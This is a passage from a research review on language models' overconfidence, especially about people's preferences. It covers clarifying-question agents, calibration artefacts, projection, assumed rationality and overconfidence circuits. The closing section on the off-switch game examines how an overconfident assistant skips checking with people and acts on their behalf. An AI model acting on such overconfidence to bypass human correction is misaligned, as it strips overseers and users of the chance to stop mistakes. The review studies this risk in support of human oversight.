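The rule depends on calibration. If the assistant puts the chance of a refusal at 95% when it is really 70%, it calculates an expected loss of 0.05 in the first row and goes ahead without asking. Its true expected loss is 0.30, three times the loss from asking.

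Real requests have too many possible meanings to list, so Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use a language model to approximate the calculation. In their question-answering test, the model proposes five things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then generates possible questions, simulates the user's answers, and updates the weights after each answer. It estimates how good its response would be with and without the answer, subtracts a penalty for asking, and either asks or responds right away, depending on which scores higher. The method belongs to the same family of models as the off-switch game, in which uncertainty about what people want gives a machine a reason to let people turn it off.

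On simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, the method satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences when the model had seen examples of other users. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. An agent that always asked scored about 6 points lower than the method. In a separate question-answering test, only the value-of-information agent reduced its total number of questions and corrections when users could easily correct a wrong answer. The users in both tests were simulated.

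The downside of asking a question can be hard to estimate. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on simulated users who lose some patience with every question and more with every rejected proposal. Once a user's patience runs out, the agent has to act on what it knows. Users can also change their minds without saying so, sometimes because a question made them reconsider. Better interaction helped the agents, but they still did far worse than agents that knew exactly what the user wanted.

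### Overconfidence or reluctance to interrupt

An agent that asks no clarifying questions may be too sure that it understood the request. It may also have decided that interrupting the user wasn't worthwhile, or never have checked whether anything was missing. The number of questions alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

The clearest sign of overconfidence comes from GPT-5.1 on the shopping tasks. Matsnev's rule required it to ask whenever its request uncertainty was 0.5 or more, but it asked on only 10.5% of the incomplete requests. It must usually have rated its uncertainty below 0.5 on the rest, even though they no longer mentioned details the user cared about. A reluctance to interrupt could also have contributed if it led the model to report less uncertainty.

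On household tasks, by contrast, GLM-4.7 asked for clarification on 4.5% of incomplete requests when it gave a single confidence figure, and on 61% when it had to rate the request separately. It could often detect that something was missing, so its earlier failure to ask probably didn't reflect a considered judgment that the request was complete.

Training may explain some of this. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that models mainly learn to answer questions and get little guidance on when to ask them. The researchers trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of customer-service agents, rewarding it when the user's answer made the true goal seem more probable. Before training, it intervened 4.2 times per task, and the agents' success rate fell from 15.4% to 14.9%. After training, it intervened 1.3 times per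 task, and the success rate rose to 17.8%. Good training can therefore lead a model to ask fewer questions, so a low rate of asking is not in itself a fault.

Reasoning for longer does not seem to make models ask more questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few when its reasoning effort was set above low, and other reasoning models showed similar trends. The models seemed to spend the extra reasoning on composing a better answer instead of considering whether they needed more information. A habit of answering could explain this at least as well as overconfidence could, but the result doesn't show that training penalised interruptions.

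Whether agents ask questions also depends on what the user seems to allow. In the browser tests, they asked a question in 78% of the action tasks where the user wanted to review the result first, but in only 16% of those where the user told them to act. Most of the questions in the first group were requests for confirmation, so they reflect obedience more than doubt about what the user wanted.

Asking less on information tasks can be sensible, because a user can usually correct a disappointing report but can't take back an email. This reason applies less to the agents that Li and colleagues tested, because each attempt ended when the agent delivered its answer, so the simulated user couldn't correct it.

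## Is the difference about minds, or about difficulty and chance?

Difficulty and chance could explain much of models' overconfidence about people. Models often answer only 50% to 75% of questions about people correctly, and they also tend to be overconfident on factual questions that are equally hard. No published study seems to have measured the same models' confidence on factual and social questions of equal difficulty, so it is unclear how much of the overconfidence comes from the questions being about minds.

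A model that reports 80% confidence in every answer is overconfident by 5 percentage points if it gets 75% of factual questions right, and by 20 points if it predicts 60% of people's choices correctly. This gap can arise even if the two sets of questions differ only in difficulty.

Those 20 points still matter to anyone who relies on the model's prediction about Maria, but the best remedy depends on the cause. If the cause is difficulty, training a model to be less confident on all hard questions should also help with questions about people. That training might not be enough if the cause is specific to minds.

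### How much of the hard-easy effect is an artefact?

In 1977, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that people taking general-knowledge tests were overconfident when they got less than about 75% of the answers right, and underconfident when they got more right. Many psychologists treated this hard-easy effect as evidence about how people think. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that statistical artefacts could produce the same pattern, including the switch near 75%.

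Because the confidence scale has limits, random errors in reporting confidence can look like overconfidence on very hard tests and underconfidence on very easy ones. On a two-option question, confidence runs from 50% to 100%, because someone less than 50% confident in one option would choose the other. A person who gets half the answers right can therefore be overconfident by up to 50 points but can't be underconfident, while a person who gets every answer right can't be overconfident.

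The same limits apply to models. Ministral 8B was right about 54% of the time when it predicted which comments news readers would like. It could have been underconfident by at most 4 points, but overconfident by up to 46.

Luck in the test scores can also cause the effect. Suppose someone has a 75% chance of getting each question right and always reports 75% confidence, but by luck scores 80% on one short test and 70% on another. They look underconfident by 5 points on the test that seems easy and overconfident by 5 points on the one that seems hard, although the two tests were equally difficult and their confidence was perfectly calibrated.

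Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, shows how general this problem is. Let d be a person's accuracy on a test and f their average confidence, so that overconfidence is f − d. Across a series of tests, the covariance between accuracy and overconfidence is

cov(d, f − d) = sd(d) × [corr(d, f) × sd(f) − sd(d)]

where sd is the standard deviation and corr is the correlation. A negative result is a hard-easy effect, because it means that overconfidence falls as accuracy rises. The result is always negative if accuracy varies more from test to test than confidence does.

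People who pick their confidence at random show the hard-easy effect, because their confidence is unrelated to their accuracy. But perfectly calibrated people almost always show it too, because luck makes their scores vary more than their confidence. Merkle concludes that we can't tell good judges from bad ones by whether they show the effect.

Sorting answers by confidence creates a related problem. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) showed in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* that random error in people's judgments could lead some research to find them underconfident and other research to find them overconfident. Suppose someone knows they have a 60% chance of being right on half the questions and an 80% chance on the other half, but each confidence they report is randomly 10 points too high or too low.

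| Reported confidence | Share of answers right | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 10 points underconfident |
| 70% | 70% | None |
| 90% | 80% | 10 points overconfident |

This person is perfectly calibrated on average, but a researcher who looked only at the most confident answers would find 10 points of overconfidence.

The same problem affects an earlier comparison between people's predictions about each other and their general knowledge. In Griffin and Tversky's game, students predicted each other's moves about as accurately as people answer factual questions when equally confident. But the factual results came from sorting individual answers by confidence, which tends to pick out answers whose confidence was too high. A whole set of factual answers with the same average confidence would probably have been more accurate, so the comparison may understate how much more overconfident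 people are about each other than about facts.

Juslin and colleagues also reviewed studies that used two-option general-knowledge questions. The hard-easy effect almost disappeared once they accounted for the limits of the scale and chance variation in the scores. They found that questions chosen by researchers gave different results from representative samples of questions, and that difficulty did not fully explain the difference.

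Harvey (1997) disagreed that overconfidence was an artefact, arguing that some overconfidence remained after researchers had dealt with unrepresentative questions. Harvey also argued that those who blamed random error were using "overconfidence" to mean something quite different from what psychologists had set out to explain.

At least some of the hard-easy effect in language models is real. Michael and colleagues compared models' confidence with known probabilities from life tables, so luck in the scores could not have produced the effect. It remained, although it was weak in the best-calibrated models. Chance doesn't necessarily cause overconfidence. On those questions, o3 was right 54% of the time and 54% confident.

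### Chatbots on five different tasks

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with people on five tasks. Both groups predicted American football results and Oscar winners, guessed what sketches depicted, and answered trivia and questions about life at an unnamed university. The trivia questions were hard to look up, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. After each task, both groups estimated how many answers they had got right. Each table cell gives the share of answers they got right, then the share they thought they got right.

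| Task | People | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football results | 61% / 59% | 66% / 67% | 57% / 66% |
| Oscar winners | 41% / 48% | 58% / 65% | 68% / 68% |
| Sketches | 62% / 64% | 63% / 80% | 5% / 72% |
| Trivia | 52% / 44% | 63% / 78% | 45% / 75% |
| University life | 52% / 56% | 54% / 76% | 56% / 67% |

Gemini's results look much like those of a model that always reports the same confidence. Its accuracy ranged from 5% to 68%, but its estimates stayed between 66% and 75%. It was therefore overconfident by 67 points on the sketches, while its average estimate for the Oscars matched its accuracy. The range of accuracy is too wide for luck to explain this pattern.

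None of the tasks asked what a particular person believed or would choose. The Oscars task comes closest, because the winners depend on how film academy members vote. ChatGPT was overconfident by 7 points about the Oscars and by 15 points about trivia, even though it got a smaller share of the Oscars right. This might suggest that it is better calibrated about voters than about facts.

However, Cash and colleagues used the most advanced free version of each chatbot available at the time, so the models changed during the research. ChatGPT-3.5 predicted the Oscars in March 2024, while GPT-4o answered the trivia questions in early 2025. The researchers also gave the chatbots review scores and box-office figures for the Oscar nominees. They ran each chatbot 15 times, but always on the same nine awards, so a single surprise winner could have changed its accuracy by up to 11 percentage points.

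Comparing tasks with similar accuracy gives conflicting results. Gemini was right 57% of the time about football and 56% about university life, and it was overconfident by 9 and 12 points respectively. This fits the idea that difficulty matters more than subject. But ChatGPT's results fit it less well. ChatGPT was right 58% of the time about the Oscars and 54% about university life, and it was overconfident by 7 and 22 points respectively.

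The choice of chatbot can matter as much as the task. On the trivia questions, Gemini was overconfident by 30 points, but Claude Sonnet 3.5 was underconfident by 5.

Cash and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty about things nobody can know yet, such as football results, from uncertainty about facts that someone could look up. On both prediction tasks, the chatbots' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as people's confidence did, while results on the other tasks were mixed. The researchers warn that this contrast is "highly confounded by time", because they ran the prediction studies first, with older models.

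### Politics, technology and the weather

Forecasting studies can compare subjects using the same version of a model. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) asked four models 150 yes-or-no questions about events in 2025, 25 on each of six subjects. The table compares politics with technology.

| Model | Politics: right | ECE | Technology: right | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
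| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68% | 0.25 | 68% | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64% | 0.29 | 64% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72% | 0.42 | 72% | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 | 64% | 0.17 | 68% | 0.23 |

Three of the four models were equally accurate on both subjects, so the subjects were about equally difficult for them. All four had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) on politics, which is arguably the more social subject. But the differences are only 0.02 to 0.06, and with 25 questions per subject they could easily be due to chance. The models also answered the same questions, so a few surprising outcomes could have affected all of them.

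The confidence figures may also be faulty. GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of the geopolitics questions but had an ECE of 0.45. A model with that accuracy can be so badly calibrated only if it gives low confidence to many correct answers. The model had to give an answer and a confidence, but the Brier score was calculated as if the confidence were the probability of "yes".

The examples in the paper suggest that models interpreted the request differently. When asked whether a stock index would pass a certain level, one model answered "no" with a confidence of 0.34, which looks like the probability of "yes". Another answer of "no", about whether tariffs on China would exceed 150%, had a confidence of 0.85, which looks like the probability of "no". Nel's KalshiBench seems to have had the same problem. The resulting error would depend on how often each model answered "no", which could differ between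 politics and technology.

When Karkar and Chopra gave the models up to ten news snippets per question, the gap in ECE between politics and technology grew for every model. GPT-5's ECE was 0.12 on politics and 0.30 on technology. But the news also made three of the models less accurate on technology, so the two subjects were no longer equally difficult for them.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) included more than 80 questions each on politics and economics. Eleven of the 12 models had better (lower) Brier scores on politics than on economics. For example, o3 scored 0.120 on politics and 0.135 on economics. But these scores depend on difficulty as well as calibration, and many of the economics questions were about whether a figure such as inflation would fall within a narrow range. Lu warns that Brier scores are not directly comparable across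 question sets of different difficulty.

The largest samples come from people trading on prediction markets. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. On Kalshi, events priced at a 75% chance happened about 89% of the time in politics but only 69% of the time in weather markets. At that price, traders were underconfident about politics and overconfident about the weather. The overconfidence about weather occurred mainly in the last two days before the outcome.

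Le estimates that about half of the measured variation in calibration between different kinds of trade is noise. But the finding that political prices were too cautious is more secure, because it held on both exchanges. Forecasts of events that depend on people's decisions are not always overconfident, at least when a market combines many traders' views.

Politics is still a poor proxy for other minds, because whether a law passes by a certain date depends partly on parliamentary procedure. Technology questions can also involve minds, since whether a company releases a product depends partly on what its managers decide. A difference in calibration between politics and technology therefore can't show whether a model is worse calibrated about an individual like Maria.

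### Confidence on facts, accuracy on beliefs

*CogBattery* tested 54 open models on general knowledge and on questions about minds, but it measured confidence only on general knowledge.

| Questions | Models: right | Models: confidence | People: right | People: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 66% | 86% | 72% | 79% |
| False beliefs | 77% | Not measured | 98% | Not reported |
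| True beliefs | 89% | Not measured | 99% | Not reported |

The models were overconfident by 20 points on general knowledge, compared with 7 points for people. Ministral 8B was also overconfident by about 20 points on questions about news readers, and GPT-4-turbo by about 22 points on which replies people prefer. Models can therefore be about this overconfident even when they don't have to predict anyone's thoughts or choices.

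The results can't show whether the models were better or worse calibrated about beliefs than about general knowledge. If they had been 86% confident on the false-belief questions too, they would have been overconfident by 9 points, less than half as much as on general knowledge. If they had been 97% confident, they would have been overconfident by 20 points on both.

Another task nearly provided the missing comparison. It asked questions about mental states, such as what one character thinks another knows, at seven levels of complexity, along with control questions at each level. The human version included confidence ratings, but the researchers left them out for the models. Keeping them would have shown how confident the same models were about mental states and about other questions of similar complexity.

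*CogBattery* also shows that how confidence is measured can matter a lot. On general knowledge, the models' stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.57. In the 41 models with enough usable token probabilities, those probabilities separated them much better, with an AUROC of 0.76.

Asking models to bet on their answers worked badly. When classifying strings of letters, 37 of the 54 models always placed the same bet. Gemma 3 27B classified 87% of the strings correctly but always bet low. When the researchers changed which letter stood for which bet, most models kept choosing the same letter.

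### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would use the same models, similar prompts and the same number of answer options for questions about people and about other things. It would measure both stated confidence and token probabilities, and vary the order and labels of the options. It would also have to separate questions with a settled answer from questions that depend on chance, which researchers could do with four kinds of question.

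| | Settled answer | Depends on chance |
|---|---|---|
| Not about a mind | What does an old photograph show? | Will it rain tomorrow? |
| About a mind | What does Sally believe? | Will Maria take the job? |

The photograph question could use almost the same story as the one about Sally. If someone photographs the sandwich on the table before Anne moves it, the photograph still shows it on the table. Both questions require the model to keep track of out-of-date information, but only the one about Sally involves a belief. In Liao and colleagues' stories, by contrast, GPT-4o did much better on questions about an object's real location than on questions about a character's belief.

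For the questions that depend on chance, researchers would first need to estimate how predictable people are. They could ask people the same questions several times and use how often the answers match as a rough guide, allowing for memory and real changes of mind. If the best possible prediction of people's answers would be right 70% of the time, researchers would then need a non-social task with the same limit, based on weather records or a simulated machine that fails with known probabilities.

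The two kinds of question should also be equally difficult for each model, because questions that are hard for one model may be easy for another. Researchers should match the questions using one set of the model's answers and measure calibration on another. Otherwise, they might choose factual questions on which a model scored 60% by chance when its true accuracy was 65%. The model would then look 5 points more overconfident about facts than it is.

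A fair comparison also needs representative questions. Many false-belief tests are designed to catch models that ignore what a character knows, while a random sample of trivia contains few trick questions. Comparing the two could make models look worse calibrated about minds simply because the false-belief tests contain more trick questions. New questions would also reduce the chance that a model had memorised the answers.

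If models were overconfident by 5 points on settled questions and by 15 points on questions that depend on chance, whether or not the questions were about minds, the cause would be chance. If they were overconfident by 5 points about the photograph and the rain but by 15 points about Sally and Maria, the problem would be specific to minds. If they were more overconfident about Maria than about the other three, they would be having trouble with how unpredictable people are, rather than with minds in general.

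The test would need many questions. When a model is right about 70% of the time, the standard error of the difference in overconfidence between two sets of n questions is roughly

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / n)

With 25 questions in each set, as in Karkar and Chopra's study, the standard error of the difference is 13 points, so even a 20-point difference could be due to chance. With 1,300 questions in each set, it is about 1.8 points, and the test would detect a true difference of 5 points about 80% of the time. The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Several questions about one person would be less informative than the same number about different people, so researchers would need to recruit many people.

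## What could make confidence about people go wrong in its own way?

Models may be overconfident about people because they treat their own choices as typical, overestimate how rational people are, or copy the confidence of whoever they are imitating. They may also get less feedback about people than about facts. The evidence is strongest for overestimating rationality. When GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo reasoned about which of two gambles people would take, they nearly always predicted the one with the higher average payoff, but people often chose the other. However, the experiments on these causes did not compare calibration about people with calibration about equally hard facts.

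### Treating one's own choice as typical

Projection means using one's own beliefs or preferences as a guess about someone else's. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, gave each of 320 Stanford students one of four short stories that ended in a choice. In one story, a shopper praises a supermarket to a stranger, learns that a crew has filmed the conversation, and has to decide whether to sign a release letting the supermarket use it in an advertisement. Students who would sign estimated that 76% of their peers would sign too, while students who would refuse estimated that 57% would sign.

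The gap averaged 17 points across the four stories. In 2018, Many Labs 2, a large replication project, reproduced the result of Ross and colleagues.

The name "false consensus" is slightly misleading, because people can show the effect while underestimating how many others agree with them. In another story, 80% of students preferred to write a term paper alone instead of in a group. Those students estimated that only 67% of their peers would prefer to work alone. The students who preferred group work estimated 46%, which was much further off.

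It can also be rational to use oneself as evidence. Dawes (1999) points out that common behaviour is, by definition, what a randomly chosen person is likely to do, so a single observation says something about what is common. This is true even if the person observed is oneself. Suppose someone's background knowledge about the supermarket question is worth n earlier observations, k of them of people who signed. Adding their own choice gives

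estimate = (k + own choice) / (n + 1)

where signing counts as 1 and refusing as 0. Two people with the same background knowledge who choose differently should therefore disagree by 1/(n + 1). For someone who starts out thinking every possible share is equally likely, n is 2, so the gap should be 33 points, about twice what Ross and colleagues found. A gap of 17 points is about right if n is 5. That seems too low for a question about everyday student life, but it might be reasonable for an odd situation that few students have seen anyone face.

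In *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, Krueger and Clement (1994) tested whether people project more than this argument can justify. They asked 122 students whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality questionnaire, and what share of people in general would agree with each. Compared with the approximate true shares, which the researchers knew, students overestimated the popularity of statements they agreed with more than that of the others, although the average correlation was only 0.16. In another experiment, the bias persisted even when students saw that 20 randomly chosen people had all given the same answer. By the formula above, a student's own choice should then move the estimate by less than 5 points.

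A rival explanation is that people who choose differently have pictured the situation differently. Someone who imagines looking foolish on television will refuse to sign, and will expect others to refuse for the same reason. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* reports larger effects for vaguely worded questions, which leave more room for different interpretations. On this account, people's picture of the situation produces both their choice and their estimate of what others will do, rather than the estimate being inferred from the choice.

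### Do models project?

Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, gave the same four stories to four language models, each playing 40 student characters. The models nearly always made the same choice in a given story, so there were too few opposing choices to compare. The researchers instead told the model which option it had chosen and asked what percentage of the public would agree. The table shows how many percentage points higher the estimate for an option was when the model was told it had chosen that option. The figures for people come from the 1977 study.

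| Story | People | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 70B | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket film | 18.3 | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 |
| Term paper | 21.5 | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 |
| Traffic ticket | 20.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| Space programme | 8.9 | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 |

The effect was statistically significant in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and story. It averaged 11 points, compared with 17 for people. Choi and colleagues give the human effect for the space programme story as 17.2 points, but that is the average for all four stories. GPT-4 and Llama 2 showed about twice the correct human figure for that story.

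This is weak evidence of projection, because the models may just have been reacting to the text in the prompt. When the researchers added arguments for the assigned choice, GPT-4's gap on the supermarket story rose from 8 to 20 points. But an unrelated passage raised it by almost as much, and raised Llama 2's gap from 1 point to 37. Choi and colleagues say the effect also appeared when models chose freely, though those choices were so one-sided that there was little to compare.

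The study did not check the estimates against real opinion either, so it can't show whether the models projected too much. Dawes's defence applies less well to a model, which is not a randomly chosen member of the public, but its choices still carry some information about people because it learned from their writing. Earlier sections described better evidence of a related problem, in which a model's own knowledge influences its estimate of what someone else believes.

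### Expecting people to be rational

Liu, Geng and colleagues had models predict people's choices between gambles in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (2025). A 50% chance of $12 has an expected value, or average payoff, of $6. Someone who cared only about expected value would prefer that gamble to a certain $5, but many people would take the $5.

The researchers used 9,831 problems, each answered by at least 15 people. Models either answered directly or reasoned step by step first. The table shows how closely their predictions correlated with expected value and with people's choices, where 1 is perfect.

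| | Expected value, direct | Expected value, reasoning | People's choices, direct | People's choices, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

People's own choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with expected value.

A model's predictions can correlate highly with expected value even if the model understands people. If 60% of people took the better gamble in every problem, for example, the best single guess would always be that gamble. But the paper's error figures imply that the majority took the better gamble in only about 74% of problems, while GPT-4-Turbo predicted it in about 97% after reasoning, so it must have been wrong about the majority in at least 22% of problems.

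When Liu and colleagues repeated questions in a check on 1,000 problems, models that reasoned before answering gave the same prediction every time. The study did not measure calibration, but if we treat agreement between repeated answers as confidence, GPT-4-Turbo was 100% confident yet right about the majority at most 78% of the time. Its stated confidence might have been lower.

The models may not have consistently treated people as rational. When they answered directly, their predictions followed expected value less closely than people's choices did. Asking for step-by-step reasoning may have led them to answer a question about people as if it were an arithmetic problem. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

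People make a similar mistake about each other. Liu and colleagues had language models rank 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet, a task people had already done. People's rankings almost perfectly matched those of a statistical model that assumes choosers are rational, and GPT-4o's rankings correlated with people's at 0.97. Language models could therefore have picked up this assumption of rationality from human writing.

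Other results fit the idea less well. The digital twins that almost never refused a risky but beneficial vaccine were more rational than the people they imitated. But Claude Opus 5.5, given only demographics, greatly overestimated how many people would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, even though a rational player who cares only about money never cooperates in a single round. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists 15 studies of strategic games in which models were generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to the game-theoretic solution than people were. Models may expect people to do whatever seems right in the situation, whether that means being calculating or being kind.

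In one game that reveals what players expect of each other, everyone guesses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Perfectly rational players who expect the same of everyone else all guess 0, but people most often guess around 33 or 22. Someone who guesses 0 against ordinary people expects too much of them and usually loses. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* includes a study in which models guessed closer to 0 than people had. But *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) used the same game and found that models distinguish between people's rationality and their own.

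### Are the models more rational themselves?

If models choose rationally and treat their own choices as typical, they are projecting when they expect too much rationality from people. The gamble study gives some support for this. The choices GPT-4o said it would make followed expected value about as closely (0.90) as its predictions of other people's choices did (0.94). *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) also describes models as consistent, rational and driven by outcomes.

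*Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters* (Yee and Koh, February 2026) measured eight tendencies that economists use to describe investors. It tested four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with prompts that described either a rational investor or one prone to a particular bias. Each row in the table has its own scale.

| Tendency | Rational investor | Biased investor | People |
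|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | 1.12 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| Following the crowd | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Expecting trends to continue | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Anchoring on an arbitrary number | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Share of estimated ranges that held the true value | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Selling winners and keeping losers | 0.06 | 0.21 | 1.60 |
| Overweighting small chances | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
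| Trusting a good story over the figures | 0.15 | 1.08 | 1.65 |

A loss aversion of 2.25 means that losing $100 hurts as much as winning $225 pleases. In the rational role, the models needed a possible win of only about $112 to accept an even chance of losing $100. They were less biased than people on six of the eight measures. The exceptions were anchoring and overconfidence. On overconfidence, the ranges they gave for unknown quantities contained the true value only 47% of the time, compared with 65% for people.

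Yee and Koh conclude that models are biased towards rationality unless prompted otherwise. But in their baseline prompt they told the model to act as an analytical investor who relies on expected values, so they had asked for the rationality they found. Bini and colleagues (2026) report that asking models to be rational reduces their biases. They also report that more advanced models are more human-like on tasks about preferences and often rational on tasks about beliefs.

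Recent models are also easy to sway. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models choose between standard and premium products. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the prompt described the purchase as a pleasure rather than a chore. People shift in the same direction, supposedly because they start to care more about quality and less about price, but only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt showed both changes. A model that treated its own choices as typical could therefore misjudge people even if it didn't expect them to be rational.

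None of these studies of models' own choices tested whether the models use those choices to predict anyone else's. Researchers could test this by changing a model's preferences through training, then checking whether its predictions about other people change too.

### Taking on someone else's confidence

When a model imitates a person, its stated confidence may reflect how confident that kind of person sounds. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, asked Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o to answer science questions as an expert, a layperson or a randomly chosen person. The models estimated how many of ten questions they could answer, and answered the questions separately. All three were more confident as experts and less confident as laypeople, but their accuracy hardly changed.

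Demographic roles also affected confidence. Llama and Claude were less confident when playing women than when playing men, and less confident as people aged 18 to 24 or over 55 than as people in between. Again, accuracy stayed about the same. GPT-4o showed little difference between groups. The results for race are harder to interpret because the paper describes Asian characters as more confident in one place and less confident in another.

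The models may not have made a mistake about confidence. A real layperson would be less confident about graduate-level physics, so a model playing one should sound less confident. But the model fails to match a layperson's accuracy, because it keeps answering as well as it can. The problem comes when someone treats the character's confidence as the model's own.

That confusion could easily arise in predictions about people. Suppose a model playing Maria, a nurse, predicts that she would refuse the job and gives 90% confidence. The figure could mean that Maria would feel sure of her decision, or that the prediction is 90% likely to be right. If the model associates nurses with decisiveness, it may give a high figure even when it has too little information to predict her choice. Xu and colleagues' study used only factual questions, so extending their finding to predictions about people is an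 inference. Asking the model for the probability outside the role should reduce the ambiguity.

### Too little feedback

Developers can automatically check a model's answer to a factual question, and reward the model in training if it is right or if its confidence is accurate. They seldom find out whether a prediction about a particular person came true. A model might therefore learn when to doubt its factual answers without learning when to doubt its judgments of people. This is an inference from how developers train models, not an experimental result.

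The best support for the idea that a lack of feedback causes poor calibration about people comes from the Luxembourgish news site, where training on readers' real reactions almost eliminated a model's expected calibration error. This shows that feedback can fix poor calibration, but the poor calibration may have had another cause. Similar training might have helped just as much with hard trivia.

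Models also get a lot of indirect feedback about people when they learn to predict human writing, though instruction tuning may undo some of the benefit by narrowing the range of answers they give. Even so, Claude Opus 5.5 gave fairly accurate probabilities for individuals' survey answers without special training, so direct feedback on a task isn't always necessary.

Feedback is not always enough either, at least for people. Krueger and Clement showed some students the true level of agreement after each of their 40 estimates. These students still overestimated how popular their own views were, and so did students the researchers had warned about the bias. But feedback on 40 estimates in one session is very little compared with a weather forecaster's years of practice, and such feedback works differently from training that changes a model's internal settings.

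### Causes that affect every subject

Some causes of overconfidence have nothing to do with people. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (April 2026), Zhao, He and colleagues searched two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, for the parts that raise their stated confidence. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the correct one and kept the rest of the text the same. Sometimes the model became much less confident, and the researchers used these cases to trace which parts of the network had raised its confidence in the wrong answer.

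They found a circuit, a small set of connected parts that work together. Keeping only 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, preserved at least 70% of the effect, and removing those connections eliminated about three-quarters of it. Mostly the same parts mattered for all three sets of factual questions. In Qwen, eight of the ten most important parts for one set were also in the top ten for the other two.

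The researchers then weakened the signal from these parts while the models rated their confidence. On one set of trivia questions, the ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. The improvement was smaller on multiple-choice questions. Llama's Brier score wasn't at its best when its ECE was lowest, so the strongest correction may have made its confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

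Having to produce an answer may also inflate confidence. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o 100 hard factual questions. When it gave its confidence along with each answer, its confidence averaged 87%, but it got only 31% right. When it estimated beforehand how many questions it could answer, its estimate was 25% and it got 36% right.

If the same mechanisms set a model's confidence about people, they could explain much of its overconfidence about them, even if the model has no special difficulty with minds. Zhao and colleagues tested only factual questions, but researchers could make the same adjustment while a model predicts people's choices. Overconfidence caused by these general mechanisms should then shrink for every kind of person. Any overconfidence caused by projection should remain, mostly in predictions about people who would choose differently from the model. If the model expects people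 to be more rational than they are, the resulting overconfidence should also remain, mostly in predictions about people who turn down the better gamble.

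## What follows for human oversight of AI?

Human oversight means that people can check, correct or stop what an AI system does. A system that is too sure it knows what people want will too often act without checking with them. People don't automatically correct for this overconfidence, because they tend to overestimate how accurate a model is. A system that doubts everything could also weaken oversight, because it would ask so many questions that people might stop reading them.

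### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a machine whose only goal is to do what is best for a person, but which is uncertain what that is. It can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off.

Suppose an assistant could accept the job offer on Maria's behalf. This is worth +10 if she wants the job and −30 if she doesn't, and doing nothing is worth 0. Asking her first costs 1, for the interruption. If there is an 80% chance that she wants the job, the expected values are

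accept now: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

ask first: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 − 1 = 7

Asking is better because Maria would stop the mistake. But if the assistant is 98% sure that she wants the job, it expects 9.2 from accepting and 8.8 from asking, so it accepts without asking. That is the right decision if the real chance is 98%. The table shows what happens if it is lower.

| Real chance that Maria wants the job | Accept now | Ask first | Cost of not asking |
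|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 9.2 | 8.8 | None (gains 0.4) |
| 95% | 8.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 6.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| 70% | −2.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |

Asking is better whenever the real chance of being right is below 96.7%. Slight overconfidence does little harm, because asking and acting have nearly the same value just below that threshold. Overconfidence of 18 percentage points reduces the value of the outcome by 5, half the value of doing the right job. Some models have been about that overconfident when predicting people's preferences.

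In the original game, asking is free. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, the machine never does worse by waiting. It does strictly better if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The benefit over its next-best option is

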